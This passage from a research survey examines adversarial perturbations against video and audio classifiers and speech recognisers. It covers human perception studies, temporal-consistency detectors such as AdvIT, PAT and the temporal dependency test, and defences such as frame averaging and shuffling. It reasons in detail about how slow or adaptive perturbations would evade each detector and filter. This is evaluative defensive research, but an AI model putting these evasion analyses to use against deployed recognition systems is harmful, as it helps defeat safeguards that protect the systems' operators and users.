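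| Test | Participants | Task | Altered recordings | Unaltered recordings | Asked to find tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleFool, naturalness | 80 | Rate 10 altered and 10 clean videos | 51% natural | 57% natural | No |
| StyleFool, realness | 80 | Say which videos are real in 10 pairs | 32% of answers fully correct | Shown in the same pairs | Yes |
| SMACK, speech | 168 | Transcribe 12 clips and rate their quality | 3.58 out of 5; noise attack 1.89 | 3.77 | No |
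| SMACK, speakers | 168 (same people) | Judge whether two clips share a speaker, and rate quality | 3.61 out of 5; noise attack 2.17 | 3.77 and 3.82 | No |
| RoVISQ | 55 | Rate visible noise | 41.9% and 61.1% gave the worst score | 82.2% gave the best score | No |

For StyleFool, Cao and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the realness test, participants saw the original and altered videos side by side. They could answer that the first was real, the second was real, both were real, or neither was real, or that they couldn't tell.

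Participants were right in 32 percent of answers, had the two videos the wrong way round in 31 percent, called both real in 25 percent, called both unreal in 4 percent, and were undecided in 8 percent. A random choice among these five answers would be right 20 percent of the time, although Cao and colleagues describe the 32 percent as much worse than random guessing. Participants' judgements of each video separately are more informative. Leaving out the undecided answers, they called 62 percent of the clean videos real and 61 percent of the altered ones.

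Participants therefore couldn't tell which version was authentic, at least on the videos and screens they used. They may still have noticed the perturbations, because StyleFool changes the colours and textures of the whole picture. Someone could easily see that two videos differ without knowing which is the original. The result is evidence that the altered videos look plausible, which may be all an attacker needs if nobody has the original.

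The naturalness test is less conclusive. Cao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 and conclude that the altered videos remain comfortable to watch, but a p-value just above the significance threshold doesn't show that two groups are equal. With at most 800 ratings in each group, a 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, even if all the ratings are independent. The altered videos may well look somewhat less natural.

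Inattentive participants would also have produced results near chance. The study discarded answers given in under 10 seconds, but its protocol doesn't mention any videos with obvious faults to check who was paying attention. Participants took about an hour on average to judge 20 videos or 10 pairs, although the videos averaged only 7 seconds, so some participants were probably doing something else at the same time.

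In the SMACK study, Yu and colleagues used a silent file, a burst of noise and a recording of speech to filter out distracted listeners. They didn't tell participants the purpose of the study or ask them whether a recording had been altered. Participants rated SMACK's recordings slightly below the originals and far above those of an older attack that adds noise. They also transcribed SMACK's recordings fairly well, getting 4.7 percent of words wrong, compared with 2.2 percent for the originals and 18.8 percent for the noise attack.

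Listeners in the speaker test rarely mistook a SMACK recording for the voice of the person it was meant to imitate. When they compared the two voices, they answered wrongly or were unsure 7.8 percent of the time, versus 4.6 percent for two ordinary recordings of different people.

Yu and colleagues conclude that listeners had trouble discerning the attack, but a quality rating can't establish that. A recording can sound clean and still have an odd rhythm, and a listener who noticed the rhythm would have had no way to report it. The study also used only four clips or pairs of each kind, so one unusually good or bad recording could shift an average noticeably.

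In RoVISQ, volunteers aged 20 to 40 who didn't know the aim of the research watched the original videos and two attacked versions. The attack was meant to make the picture worse after compression, so the volunteers' low ratings mean the attack succeeded. Chang and colleagues argue that the perturbation is invisible before compression, but they support this with example images and didn't ask the volunteers about it.

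None of the three studies compares a slow perturbation with a fast one. StyleFool showed participants only its finished videos, not versions made without the temporal loss or by a noise-only attack. SMACK beat a noise attack by a wide margin, but the two attacks differ in almost every respect, so the margin can't be attributed to slower changes.

### What automatic scores capture

Most attack papers judge quality with software because it is cheaper than recruiting people. Two common measures, peak signal-to-noise ratio and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, both compare each altered frame with its original. Neither depends on the order of the frames, so shuffling the altered video and its original in the same way would leave the average scores unchanged, even though a viewer would see something completely different.

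These scores also don't always match what people notice. StyleFool's videos have a structural similarity of 0.40 to 0.58, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.67 to 0.80 for three noise-based attacks. StyleFool's signal-to-noise ratio is 13 to 19 decibels, yet participants couldn't pick out the altered videos. RoVISQ's attacks typically left higher ratios, about 27 to 30 decibels on the datasets used in its survey, but most participants saw heavy noise. The two studies used different questions and videos, but the ratio ranks their results in the wrong order, so it is a poor guide to what people will notice.

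Gao and colleagues describe the videos from ReToMe-VA as temporally imperceptible, but the VBench flicker score they use ignores how small differences between frames add up. At 25 frames a second, a 1 Hz swing in brightness or colour can be 4.7 times as large as a 5 Hz swing with the same average difference between frames. Viewers might not find the larger, slower swing more noticeable if it changes brightness over a large area, but they probably would if it changes colour.

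VBench computes its motion score by removing every other frame, reconstructing the missing frames from their neighbours with a neural network, and measuring the error. Rapid alternation produces a large error because the change doesn't appear in the neighbouring frames. A steady fade produces almost none, however far it goes, because each missing frame lies halfway between the two around it. A good score therefore shows that the video has no sudden jumps, but a viewer might still see a strong tint.

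Automatic scores of sound quality can also miss slow changes. *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (Rix, Beerends and colleagues, 2001) describes a method that partly corrects for steady filtering and changes in volume before it compares two recordings, because it was designed to rate phone networks, where listeners tolerate both. A slow perturbation that acts like an equaliser could therefore score better than it sounds.

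Predicted ratings, such as those that Xu and Yu and colleagues use, don't require the original recording. They can reflect noise and distortion but not changes in a speaker's voice or rhythm. They seem reasonably close to listeners' ratings of overall quality. Software gave SMACK's recordings averages of 3.31 and 3.37, and listeners gave the samples they heard 3.58 and 3.61. Xu's one-point gain from the smoothness penalty is therefore probably a real improvement in quality, though it doesn't show how many listeners would notice the perturbation.

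### A test that isolates slowness

A fair test has to hold the attack's success fixed, because a slow perturbation that nobody sees is useless if it no longer fools the classifier. For video, it could run as follows:

1. Choose one classifier and a few hundred videos that it labels correctly.
2. Compute perturbations restricted to separate frequency bands, for example 0.3 to 1 Hz, 1 to 3 Hz, 3 to 6 Hz and 6 to 12 Hz. Make one set that changes only brightness and another that changes only colour.
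3. Increase the size of the perturbations in each band until the fooling ratio reaches the same level, such as 80 percent. If a band can't reach it at any reasonable size, report that as a result.
4. Show viewers the original and altered versions of a clip one after the other, in random order, and make them choose which one was altered. Guessing is right half the time.
5. Include some clips with obvious flicker to identify viewers who aren't paying attention.

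The slow perturbations will probably have to be larger, so the test measures whether their lower speed makes them harder to notice despite their size. If viewers are right 75 percent of the time with the fastest band and 55 percent with the slowest, slowness helps the attacker. Distinguishing 55 percent from guessing takes roughly 800 answers, which could come from 40 viewers judging 20 clips each. The clips should vary, since a flicker that is obvious on a blank wall may go unnoticed in a crowded street.

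A forced-choice test measures the limit of what people can detect when they know something is wrong. A second group should watch single clips without being warned and then say whether they noticed anything unusual, which is closer to how an ordinary viewer watches. The results on slow change deafness suggest that the two groups could differ greatly.

For sound, the bands should be defined by how quickly the perturbation's loudness and mix of frequencies change, perhaps at 0.5, 4, 16 and 70 Hz. Every version should cover the same range of pitches, or the test would mix up the effect of slow changes with that of low pitch. Listeners should hear the perturbations over both speech and steady background noise, because the rhythm of speech may hide a 4 Hz fluctuation that would be noticeable over steady noise.

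## Can detectors that check consistency over time catch them?

Detectors that check consistency over time would probably miss most slow perturbations, although apparently no one has published a test on one known to be slow. These detectors look for disagreement between neighbouring parts of a recording, and a perturbation that those parts share causes little disagreement. They do much better against the attacks their designers chose to test, which mostly perturb each frame separately or perturb only a few frames.

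Most of the results below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). A detector gives every recording a suspicion score, and the AUC is the probability that a random attacked recording scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, so an operator can't tell from a high value how many false alarms to expect.

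### Predicting a frame from earlier ones

The best-known video detector, which Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe in *AdvIT*, works on one frame at a time:

1. Estimate the optical flow from an earlier frame to the frame under test.
2. Add random noise to the flow, then use it to move the earlier frame's pixels to their new positions. The result is a pseudo frame, a prediction of what the current frame should look like.
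3. Run the model on the real frame and on the pseudo frame.
4. Raise an alarm if the two outputs differ too much.

The detector can repeat this with several earlier frames and combine the results. The method relies on the assumption that a perturbation depends on the exact position of each pixel, so moving the pixels stops it working but leaves people and objects recognisable.

AdvIT measures disagreement differently depending on the task. For object detection, it checks how well the model's boxes on the pseudo frame overlap with those on the real frame, ignoring their labels. For action recognition, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class scores for the real and pseudo frames.

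Xiao and colleagues tested attacks that perturbed each frame independently. They report areas of 0.97 to 1.00 on object detection, human pose estimation and segmentation (labelling every pixel). With five earlier frames, the area was 1.00 in every test. They ran each test twice, once with clean earlier frames and once with attacked ones.

The second version is more informative about slow perturbations. In one segmentation test, the attacker tried to make the text "ICCV 2019" appear in the model's output. If a perturbation on the earlier frame had still worked after the pixels were moved, both outputs would have contained the same text and the detector would have measured little difference between them. But the detector separated attacked from clean frames perfectly, which suggests that moving the pixels destroys perturbations of this kind.

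Stronger perturbations were harder to catch in object detection. With one earlier frame, the area fell from 0.98 to 0.84 as the limit on the perturbation rose from 2 brightness levels to 32. Using five earlier frames raised it to 0.95. A strong perturbation may keep more of its effect when its pixels move.

### Comparing the labels of neighbouring frames

A simpler detector needs no optical flow. Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, classify each frame separately and count the frames whose label differs from the labels on both sides:

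exception index = (1/T) · Σₙ [f(n) ≠ f(n−1) and f(n) ≠ f(n+1)]

Here f(n) is the label of frame n, T is the number of frames, and the bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a clean video's labels should be steady. Jia and colleagues expect a perturbation to grow as it passes through the network's layers, which would make the labels of attacked frames change erratically.

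An index below 0.175 counts as clean, 0.175 to 0.3 as an attack on a few frames, and anything higher as an attack on every frame. A 40-frame clip therefore triggers an alarm once seven frames disagree with both neighbours.

Jia and colleagues chose these thresholds using 500 clean UCF101 videos and attacked versions of them. They used Wei and colleagues' sparse attack to perturb a few frames of a video, and Li and colleagues' live-stream attack to perturb the whole video. At a threshold of 0.175, the detector caught 88 percent of the attacked videos, and 68 percent of the videos it flagged had been attacked.

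Those two numbers imply a very high false alarm rate. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and clean videos, the detector flagged about 41 percent of the clean ones. The paper describes twice as many attacked videos as clean ones, but its figures don't fit that mix, because at the lowest threshold they would require about 1,640 alarms from 1,500 videos.

### Training on simulated perturbations

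Thakur and Li (2021), in *PAT*, train a detector without showing it a real attack. They first turn each frame Xₜ into a "transition frame":

(Xₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₊₁)/2 − Xₜ

This is half the second difference of the video. A still background cancels out, and so does any pixel that brightens or darkens at a steady rate. Irregular motion remains, along with any perturbation that differs between frames.

A small convolutional network learns to tell clean transition frames from ones with added random noise. The strength of the noise varies from frame to frame so the network learns to recognise more than one strength. At test time, a video counts as attacked if the network flags at least three of its frames.

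| Dataset and attack | Frame detection rate | Video detection rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, a few frames perturbed | 83.6% | 92.9% | 0.976 |
| UCF101, every frame perturbed | 83.5% | 88.3% | 0.941 |
| Jester, a few frames perturbed | 75.9% | 80.7% | not given |

The detector needs the transition frames. When Thakur and Li trained the same network on ordinary frames, its detection rate was 51 to 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Varying the noise strength also helps, mainly against attacks on every frame, where the detection rate with a single fixed strength was at most 65 percent. The whole check takes about 0.01 seconds per video on a graphics card.

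Thakur and Li compare PAT's area of 0.942 on a mixture of both attacks with a score of 77 percent for the label comparison. They may be comparing two different measures, because 77 percent is also the highest F1 score in Jia and colleagues' paper, and F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold. On the sparse attack, Thakur and Li report 0.97 for AdvIT, practically the same as for PAT.

The attack on every frame is again the one from Li and colleagues, whose circular perturbation for UCF101 looked nearly the same throughout the clip. A constant perturbation would vanish from the transition frames, so a video detection rate of 88 percent is surprising. Thakur and Li attacked a different, recurrent network, and the perturbation that fooled it may have changed more over time, which could explain the high rate. They don't report the perturbation's roughness. If it was low, PAT can detect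 slow perturbations, and the argument below is incomplete.

### Transcribing half a recording

The main consistency check for sound comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. It works on speech recognisers:

1. Transcribe the first part of the recording by itself, for example the first half.
2. Transcribe the whole recording and keep the matching part of the transcript.
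3. Compare the two texts, usually by the share of words that differ, and raise an alarm if they disagree too much.

The test relies on the attacker tuning the perturbation to the entire recording, so that the perturbation stops working when part of the recording is missing. The recogniser transcribed one clean recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, it transcribed the whole recording as "this is an adversarial example" but the first half as "thes on adequate".

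Yang and colleagues used an attack that makes the speech recogniser DeepSpeech return a phrase of the attacker's choice. Their test, which cuts each recording in half, detected the attack with areas under the ROC curve of 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings, and 0.936 on Common Voice, a set of volunteer recordings. A small recurrent network that they trained on clean and attacked recordings reached only 0.645 and 0.712. The test also caught all of their examples from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music.

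They didn't test it on classifiers of one-second spoken commands, because such short clips have no obvious temporal dependency. The good results are therefore for transcription, and there is no equivalent evidence for audio classifiers that return a single label. The natural adaptation would be to compare the labels of a clip's two halves, but many everyday recordings would fail that test without any attack. For example, a clip with a dog bark in its first half and silence in its second should get two different labels.

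### Speech attacks that pass the test

Three groups have since reported attacks that the temporal dependency test detects poorly. The first, from *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), removes quiet components of speech that listeners hardly need but recognisers rely on. It wasn't designed with the test in mind. The attacker can make the transcript wrong but can't choose its wording.

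Abdullah and colleagues ran the test with Google's speech service on 266 attacked and 534 clean recordings, and the area under the curve was 0.527. They left out about a fifth of the attacked recordings, which produced no transcript, whether whole or cut. Two empty transcripts match perfectly, so including these recordings would probably have made the detector's result even worse.

This attack probably passes the test because it doesn't need the whole recording. If it distorts each stretch of speech enough to cause an error there, the recogniser can make much the same error whether or not the rest of the recording follows. Abdullah and colleagues didn't limit how quickly their perturbation changes, so the experiment shows only that a perturbation can pass the test if its parts work independently.

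*Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack designed to preserve the property that the test checks while still making the speech recognizer output a chosen phrase. With recordings cut in half, the test's area under the ROC curve was 0.524 for this attack, compared with 0.930 for the older one. The area varied with where the recordings were cut and how the texts were compared, and reached 0.885 at one setting, so a defender with the right settings could still detect many of the attacks.

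Part of that drop may come from a difference in recognisers. The figures for the older attack match those that Yang and colleagues published for DeepSpeech, a recurrent network, whereas Zhang and colleagues attacked Wav2letter+, which is convolutional. A convolutional recogniser may depend less on distant parts of a recording and so give more consistent transcripts whichever attack is used. Running both attacks on the same recogniser would separate the effect of the attack from that of the recogniser.

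Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, also report attacks that are much harder to detect than earlier ones, so the result is less likely to depend on one recogniser. But an attack can preserve temporal dependency even if its perturbation changes quickly, and none of these three experiments measures how quickly the perturbation changes.

### When neighbouring frames share the perturbation

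How the video detectors would respond to a slow perturbation must mostly be inferred. If an attacker adds the same colour shift to every pixel of a frame and varies it over time as a sine wave, moving pixels around doesn't alter the shift. AdvIT's pseudo frame therefore contains the earlier frame's shift, while the real frame contains the current one, and only the difference between the two shifts can cause disagreement. For PAT, the corresponding quantity is half the second difference of the shift over time.

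The table gives the largest value that remains in each comparison, as a share of the perturbation's peak, for a video at 25 frames per second.

| Speed of the shift | AdvIT, one frame back | AdvIT, three frames back | AdvIT, five frames back | PAT's transition frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 Hz | 6% | 19% | 31% | 0.2% |
| 1 Hz | 25% | 74% | 118% | 3% |
| 3 Hz | 74% | 181% | 190% | 27% |
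| 12.5 Hz | 200% | 200% | 200% | 200% |

PAT is much less sensitive than AdvIT to slow changes. A 1 Hz shift with a peak of 4 brightness levels would leave about an eighth of a level in the transition frame, less than the rounding in an ordinary video file. AdvIT does better when it uses frames from further back, because five frames span a fifth of a second, long enough for a 1 Hz shift to change noticeably.

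AdvIT compares the model's outputs, so a difference in the pixels may not trigger an alarm. If the model produces the same wrong output under the earlier shift and the current one, the outputs match. An attack that keeps the model's output constant during the clip, or changes it slowly, would therefore be the hardest for AdvIT to catch.

Whole-frame flicker has another advantage against PAT because it changes every pixel together, whereas the simulated noise varies independently from pixel to pixel. Training on that noise therefore doesn't necessarily prepare a network to recognise even fast flicker. The low detection score for flicker in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, described earlier, shows that flicker can be hard to detect, though that comparison doesn't isolate slow flicker.

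A constant pattern with fine spatial detail would vanish from PAT's transition frames, but AdvIT might still catch it. Where the scene moves, the optical flow shifts the earlier frame's pattern too, so it no longer lines up with the pattern on the current frame. The random noise in the flow also scrambles fine detail. Smoothness in time may therefore not be enough to evade AdvIT, and smoothness in space would probably help.

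The label comparison looks the easiest to pass. It counts a frame only if its label differs from the labels of both neighbours, so a video scores zero if every frame has the same wrong label. It also scores zero if the labels change every two frames, because each frame still agrees with one neighbour. A slow perturbation would tend to produce long runs of one label, and a perturbation aimed at a network that processes the whole clip may leave the labels of single frames unchanged.

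The temporal dependency test would probably miss a slow change in the balance of frequencies if the attacker only wanted a wrong transcript. Such a change affects the first half of a recording the same way whether or not the second half follows. Producing a chosen phrase with slow changes is harder, because the attacker has to suggest particular sounds at particular moments.

### A restyled video against AdvIT

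The closest published test of this reasoning uses StyleFool, the restyling attack. Cao and colleagues ran AdvIT on 50 attacked videos from UCF101 and 50 from HMDB-51, using three earlier frames for each comparison. AdvIT's area under the ROC curve was 0.52 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It reached 0.92 to 0.99 on three attacks that add noise, so the low result wasn't due to a faulty implementation of AdvIT.

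The result makes sense because the shifted frame in StyleFool's temporal loss is essentially AdvIT's pseudo frame. StyleFool makes its pixels match the real frame's, so a classifier is likely to give similar outputs for both.

Cao and colleagues also credit the temporal loss, but they didn't run AdvIT on videos restyled without it. A strong change of colour and texture might survive the move between frames even without that loss. Their result shows that AdvIT can fail when the perturbation δ follows the content. StyleFool's δ generally doesn't change slowly at each fixed pixel, so the result doesn't show how AdvIT handles perturbations that do.

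The small detector that Pialla and colleagues trained for time series is weak evidence on whether consistency checks can catch smooth attacks, because it learned from examples of each attack instead of using a fixed definition of consistency.

### Attackers who know the detector

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT against an adaptive attack that searches for a perturbation producing the target output on both the current frame and the pseudo frames, averaging over 30 random draws of the flow noise in each round. They report that the detection rate stays almost the same, and that a perturbation tuned to one method of estimating optical flow rarely works against another.

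This attacker's search adjusts only the current frame, but the pixels of a pseudo frame come from earlier frames. The perturbation can therefore influence the pseudo frame only indirectly, by distorting the optical flow. An attacker who edits a whole video could adjust all its frames together, so resistance to this weaker attack is little evidence of resistance to a perturbation that the frames share.

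Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their speech test. The first perturbed only the part of the recording that the detector transcribes separately, and it worked for 2 percent of recordings. The second attacked the two parts separately and joined them, but it failed because the joined recording no longer produced the phrase the attacker wanted. The third optimised the transcripts of the whole recording and of its first part together, and it was much more effective when the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording.

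| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Detector's cut | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | 0.607 |
| One half | Two thirds | 0.957 |
| One half | Random | 0.889 |
| Five cuts between one half and five sixths | One half | 0.736 |
| Five cuts between one half and five sixths | Random | 0.734 |
| Random | Random | 0.873 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, choosing the cut at random helps the detector against an attacker who prepares for only one cut. An attacker who prepares for five still reduces the area to 0.734, well below the 0.930 that the test reached on an attacker who ignored it. These figures are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that a detector with a random cut appears to be robust in all cases.

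Neither Jia and colleagues nor Thakur and Li report an adaptive test.

*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent detector, TRAIT, which avoids the problem of shared perturbations by using copies of the model saved during training, about 100 in one example. TRAIT runs an input through every copy and measures how far each answer is from the final model's. Attacked inputs tend to produce a different sequence of distances from clean ones. "Temporal" here refers to the model's training history, not to time in the recording.

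Gao and colleagues report that their detector, TRAIT, catches more than 97 percent of attacked images, texts and sounds while wrongly rejecting 1 percent of clean inputs. The attacks include SMACK, which changes the rhythm and pitch of speech. The researchers also report that TRAIT withstands adaptive attacks. Because TRAIT never compares neighbouring moments, a slow perturbation has no obvious advantage over a fast one. But the experiments don't include video, where running every clip through dozens of models would take a lot of computation.

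### How many alarms are real?

Even a detector that catches most attacks can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of attacked clips, wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, and checks 100,000 clips of which one in 1,000 is under attack:

- Of the 100 attacked clips, it flags 90.
- Of the 99,900 clean clips, it flags 4,995.
- Of its 5,085 alarms, 90 are real, which is 1.8 percent.

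An operator who investigates every alarm would find about 55 false ones for each real attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent.

The published detectors are hard to place on this scale because an area under the curve doesn't determine a false alarm rate. At Jia and colleagues' threshold, with an estimated false alarm rate of 41 percent, about one alarm in 470 would be real. With TRAIT's reported 97 percent detection and 1 percent false rejections, nearly 9 percent of alarms would be real, which still means ten false alarms for every attack.

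Live video adds to the problem because it produces so many clips. The system in Pony and colleagues' lamp experiment classified its most recent frames twice a second, which would be 172,800 times a day. A detector that checked every clip and had a false alarm rate of 5 percent would raise about 8,600 false alarms a day. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove many of them if they occurred at random, but an unusual scene can trigger false alarms for minutes at a time.

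Slow perturbations make false alarms harder to avoid. AdvIT and PAT would probably miss a slow attack because neighbouring frames barely differ, which is also why they can ignore a passing cloud or a gradual fade. A detector sensitive enough to catch slow drift would lose that tolerance and have to distinguish attacks from sunsets, dimmed lamps, automatic exposure and film fades, and in audio from speakers walking away from the microphone or music fading out.

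If 10 percent of the clean clips in the example contained such a change, and the detector wrongly flagged half of those, it would raise nearly 5,000 more false alarms. The share of alarms that are real would fall from 1.8 to about 0.9 percent. A separate light sensor in the room could expose an edit to the video file by showing whether the light in the room actually changed. It wouldn't expose an attacker who uses a lamp, because then the light does change.

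## Can slow perturbations be filtered out or trained away?

Smoothing a recording over time does little against slow perturbations, because it preserves whatever changes slowly. Shuffling the frames of a video works fairly well against the flickering attack, but it does not change a constant perturbation. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked inputs correctly, completely stopped a smooth attack on more than half of the time series datasets in one experiment. The video experiments described below do not include slow perturbations.

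### Averaging neighbouring frames

The simplest filter over time replaces each frame with the average of the frames around it. Changes that reverse from frame to frame largely cancel, while a change that neighbouring frames share survives. For an oscillation at f cycles per frame, averaging n frames multiplies its height by

sin(πnf) / (n · sin(πf))

The table gives the share that remains in a video at 30 frames a second, ignoring any reversal of sign.

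| Frequency | Average of 5 frames | Average of 15 frames | Average of 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 Hz | 99% | 90% | 64% |
| 1 Hz | 96% | 64% | 0% |
| 3 Hz | 65% | 22% | 0% |
| 5 Hz | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| 15 Hz | 20% | 7% | 0% |

Averaging over five frames cuts 15 Hz flicker to a fifth but barely reduces a 1 Hz swing. The single-video flicker of Pony and colleagues typically runs at about 3.4 Hz in video at 25 frames a second, so the same filter would leave about 40 percent of it. Averaging over a full second removes the 1 Hz swing, but it also blurs a second of movement into every frame. Averaging over any number of frames leaves a constant perturbation unchanged.

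Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, measured how much of a perturbation survives such filters. Their perturbations are meant to protect people. Someone who posts videos of themselves adds a perturbation so that a video generator can't reproduce their face. The target is the generator's encoder, which compresses the frames into a much smaller set of numbers, and the opponent is a person who tries to filter the perturbation out first. They tried seven operations:

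- averaging each frame with the next one
- replacing each frame with the average of its two neighbours
- averaging five frames
- averaging with weights that follow a bell curve
- removing all but the slowest frequencies
- halving the frame rate and restoring it
- dropping 30 percent of the frames at random and filling each gap with the nearest remaining frame

To score each operation T, they compared the perturbation's effect on the encoder E before and after it:

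‖E(T(V + δ)) − E(T(V))‖² / ‖E(V + δ) − E(V)‖²

A ratio of 0 means the operation erased the perturbation's effect, and 1 means the effect is as strong as before. When the perturbation's frames were computed independently, all seven operations brought the ratio close to 0. The more alike a perturbation's neighbouring frames were, the more of its effect survived.

Their own method uses a nine-frame perturbation that repeats throughout the video. Each frame is the average of all earlier frames plus an adjustable part. This steers the optimiser towards similar frames but doesn't guarantee them, since the adjustable part can still produce any nine-frame sequence. The objective also rewards perturbations that still work after each pair of neighbouring frames is averaged.

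The next table shows how closely faces from a generator trained on the protected videos resembled the real person. Lower scores mean better protection, and the score without protection was 0.623.

| Perturbation | No filter | Five-frame average | Bell-curve average | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed per video, no consistency | 0.001 | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.503 |
| Full method | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.097 |
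| Full method without the average of earlier frames | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.300 |

The inconsistent perturbation gave almost perfect protection only before filtering. The full method was weaker on unfiltered videos but kept its effect after filtering. The last two rows differ only in the averaging of earlier frames, which worsened the score by 0.15 on unfiltered videos and improved it by 0.09 to 0.20 on filtered ones.

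The full method's scores improved after filtering, which is odd because a filter can hardly strengthen a perturbation. The blur itself may have made the generated faces less lifelike, but Huang and colleagues give no scores for filtered videos without a perturbation.

The low-pass result is also hard to explain. At 24 frames a second, a nine-frame pattern repeats 2.7 times a second, so it contains a constant part and almost nothing else below 2.7 Hz. With the published setting, the filter would remove everything above about 1.4 Hz from one of their 121-frame clips, so nearly all of the surviving effect would have to come from the constant part. Yet when they optimised a single frame and repeated it throughout, the later part of the video stayed recognisable. Perhaps they applied the filter to shorter stretches, where it would let faster changes through.

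A filter removes the same things from the pixels whichever network receives them, so this part of the result should carry over to classifiers. The perturbation that remains may do a different amount of damage to an action classifier than to a video generator's encoder, because the two are trained for different purposes.

A defender could instead remove the slow changes. Against whole-frame flicker, one could shift every frame so that its average red, green and blue match fixed values. This cancels a uniform colour shift at any speed, including a constant tint, except where pixels were clipped. An attacker could get around it by brightening one half of the frame and darkening the other, which leaves the average unchanged. The shift would also remove real information about the scene's lighting. Hwang and colleagues did not include this defence in the comparison below, although flicker was one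 of their test attacks.

### Shuffling the frames

Frame shuffling relies on a difference between videos and the perturbations added to them. Video classifiers can often recognise an action from still frames, so they tolerate some disorder, whereas an ordinary perturbation depends on each frame being in its place. The defence of Hwang and colleagues builds a new clip from the one it receives:

1. Start at the first position of the new clip.
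2. Pick a random frame from the received clip that is at most h₁ places earlier or later, but not in the same place.
3. Copy h₂ consecutive frames, starting with that one, into the new clip.
4. Move forward h₂ positions and repeat until the clip is full.
5. Build ten clips this way, classify each one and combine the results.

Some frames appear twice and others disappear, so this isn't strictly a shuffle. Copying several frames at once preserves short stretches of movement, which helps the classifier on unaltered videos, but it also preserves short stretches of the perturbation.

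The best settings are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4 for I3D, and h₁ = h₂ = 2 for SlowFast. A perturbation made for one SlowFast frame also works four frames away, so frames should move by fewer than four positions. On ir-CSN and X3D, perturbations still work on nearby frames, so h₁ has to be 16. The settings appear to have been chosen on the same 1,900 videos used to produce the results, which may make the defence look slightly better than it is.

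The table shows the percentage of videos classified correctly. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is without the defence and the second is with it. Without an attack or a defence, every network scores 100 percent, because the test used only videos that all four had classified correctly.

| Network | No attack, shuffled | Flickering attack | Iterated gradient attack | One-frame attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
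| I3D | 97.7 | 29.3 → 82.8 | 0.3 → 94.1 | 0.4 → 97.7 |
| SlowFast | 95.9 | 36.1 → 80.4 | 2.3 → 89.1 | 3.3 → 95.4 |
| ir-CSN | 88.1 | 31.9 → 71.2 | 8.3 → 70.3 | 9.9 → 86.5 |
| X3D | 90.8 | 36.7 → 73.3 | 1.8 → 37.6 | 1.7 → 48.3 |

Shuffling lowers accuracy on unaltered videos by 2 to 12 points. The drop would probably be larger for gestures, where the direction of movement can be the only difference between two labels. Hwang and colleagues tested a small artificial dataset with eight classes that differed only in the direction of motion. When they put the frames in completely random order, accuracy fell to 28.7 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

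On I3D and SlowFast, flicker is the weakest of the three attacks without a defence but the strongest against the shuffling defence. It still lowers every network's accuracy by 15 to 18 points compared with unattacked shuffled videos. Some of the remaining effect may come from a constant tint or slow drift in the flicker, and some from general disruption of the picture. The published results don't include the flicker's roughness, which would be needed to separate these causes.

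Shuffling still did far better against flicker than two defences borrowed from still images. Under flicker, I3D's accuracy was 29.3 percent without a defence, 34.8 percent with random noise added to the video, and 36.8 percent when a second network then removed the noise. This makes sense because both methods target fine detail, which whole-frame flicker lacks.

Hwang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that optimises the perturbation over many random shuffles. Accuracy under this attack was 97.6 percent on I3D and 52.2 percent on X3D, which they take as evidence that the defence holds. But on all four networks the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary iterated attack, which ignores the defence. An attacker who knows about the shuffling could still use the ordinary attack, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as well. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are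 too many possible orders for the adaptive attack to cover.

A perturbation that is the same in every frame avoids that problem, because shuffling the frames does not change it. Without a defence, constant perturbations fooled these networks on 73 to 92 percent of the same videos, but Hwang and colleagues did not test them against shuffling. Reordering the video's own frames might make the attack slightly less effective.

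Smooth perturbations fall between the two cases. Shuffling moves a frame by at most h₁ places, so the perturbation at any position changes by at most

h₁ · maxₜ |δₜ₊₁ − δₜ|

If a perturbation changes by no more than 1 percent of its peak from one frame to the next, shuffling can alter it by at most 3 percent of the peak on I3D and 16 percent on ir-CSN and X3D. But such a perturbation is nearly constant within a clip. One that completes a full cycle in 32 frames changes by up to a fifth of its peak between frames, so moving a frame by three places could alter it by almost 60 percent of the peak. Shuffling should therefore weaken moderately slow perturbations and have little effect on very slow ones. Flicker usually changes several times a second, so the results for it don't establish how a very slow attack would fare.

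### Compressing the video

Compression discards detail to save space, so it might remove a perturbation as a side effect. RoVISQ, the attack on video compression described earlier, included the compression system in its optimisation, and the resulting perturbations reportedly fooled a classifier of the decompressed video more than 90 percent of the time. NetFlick's flicker also survived neural compression well enough to fool gesture classifiers.

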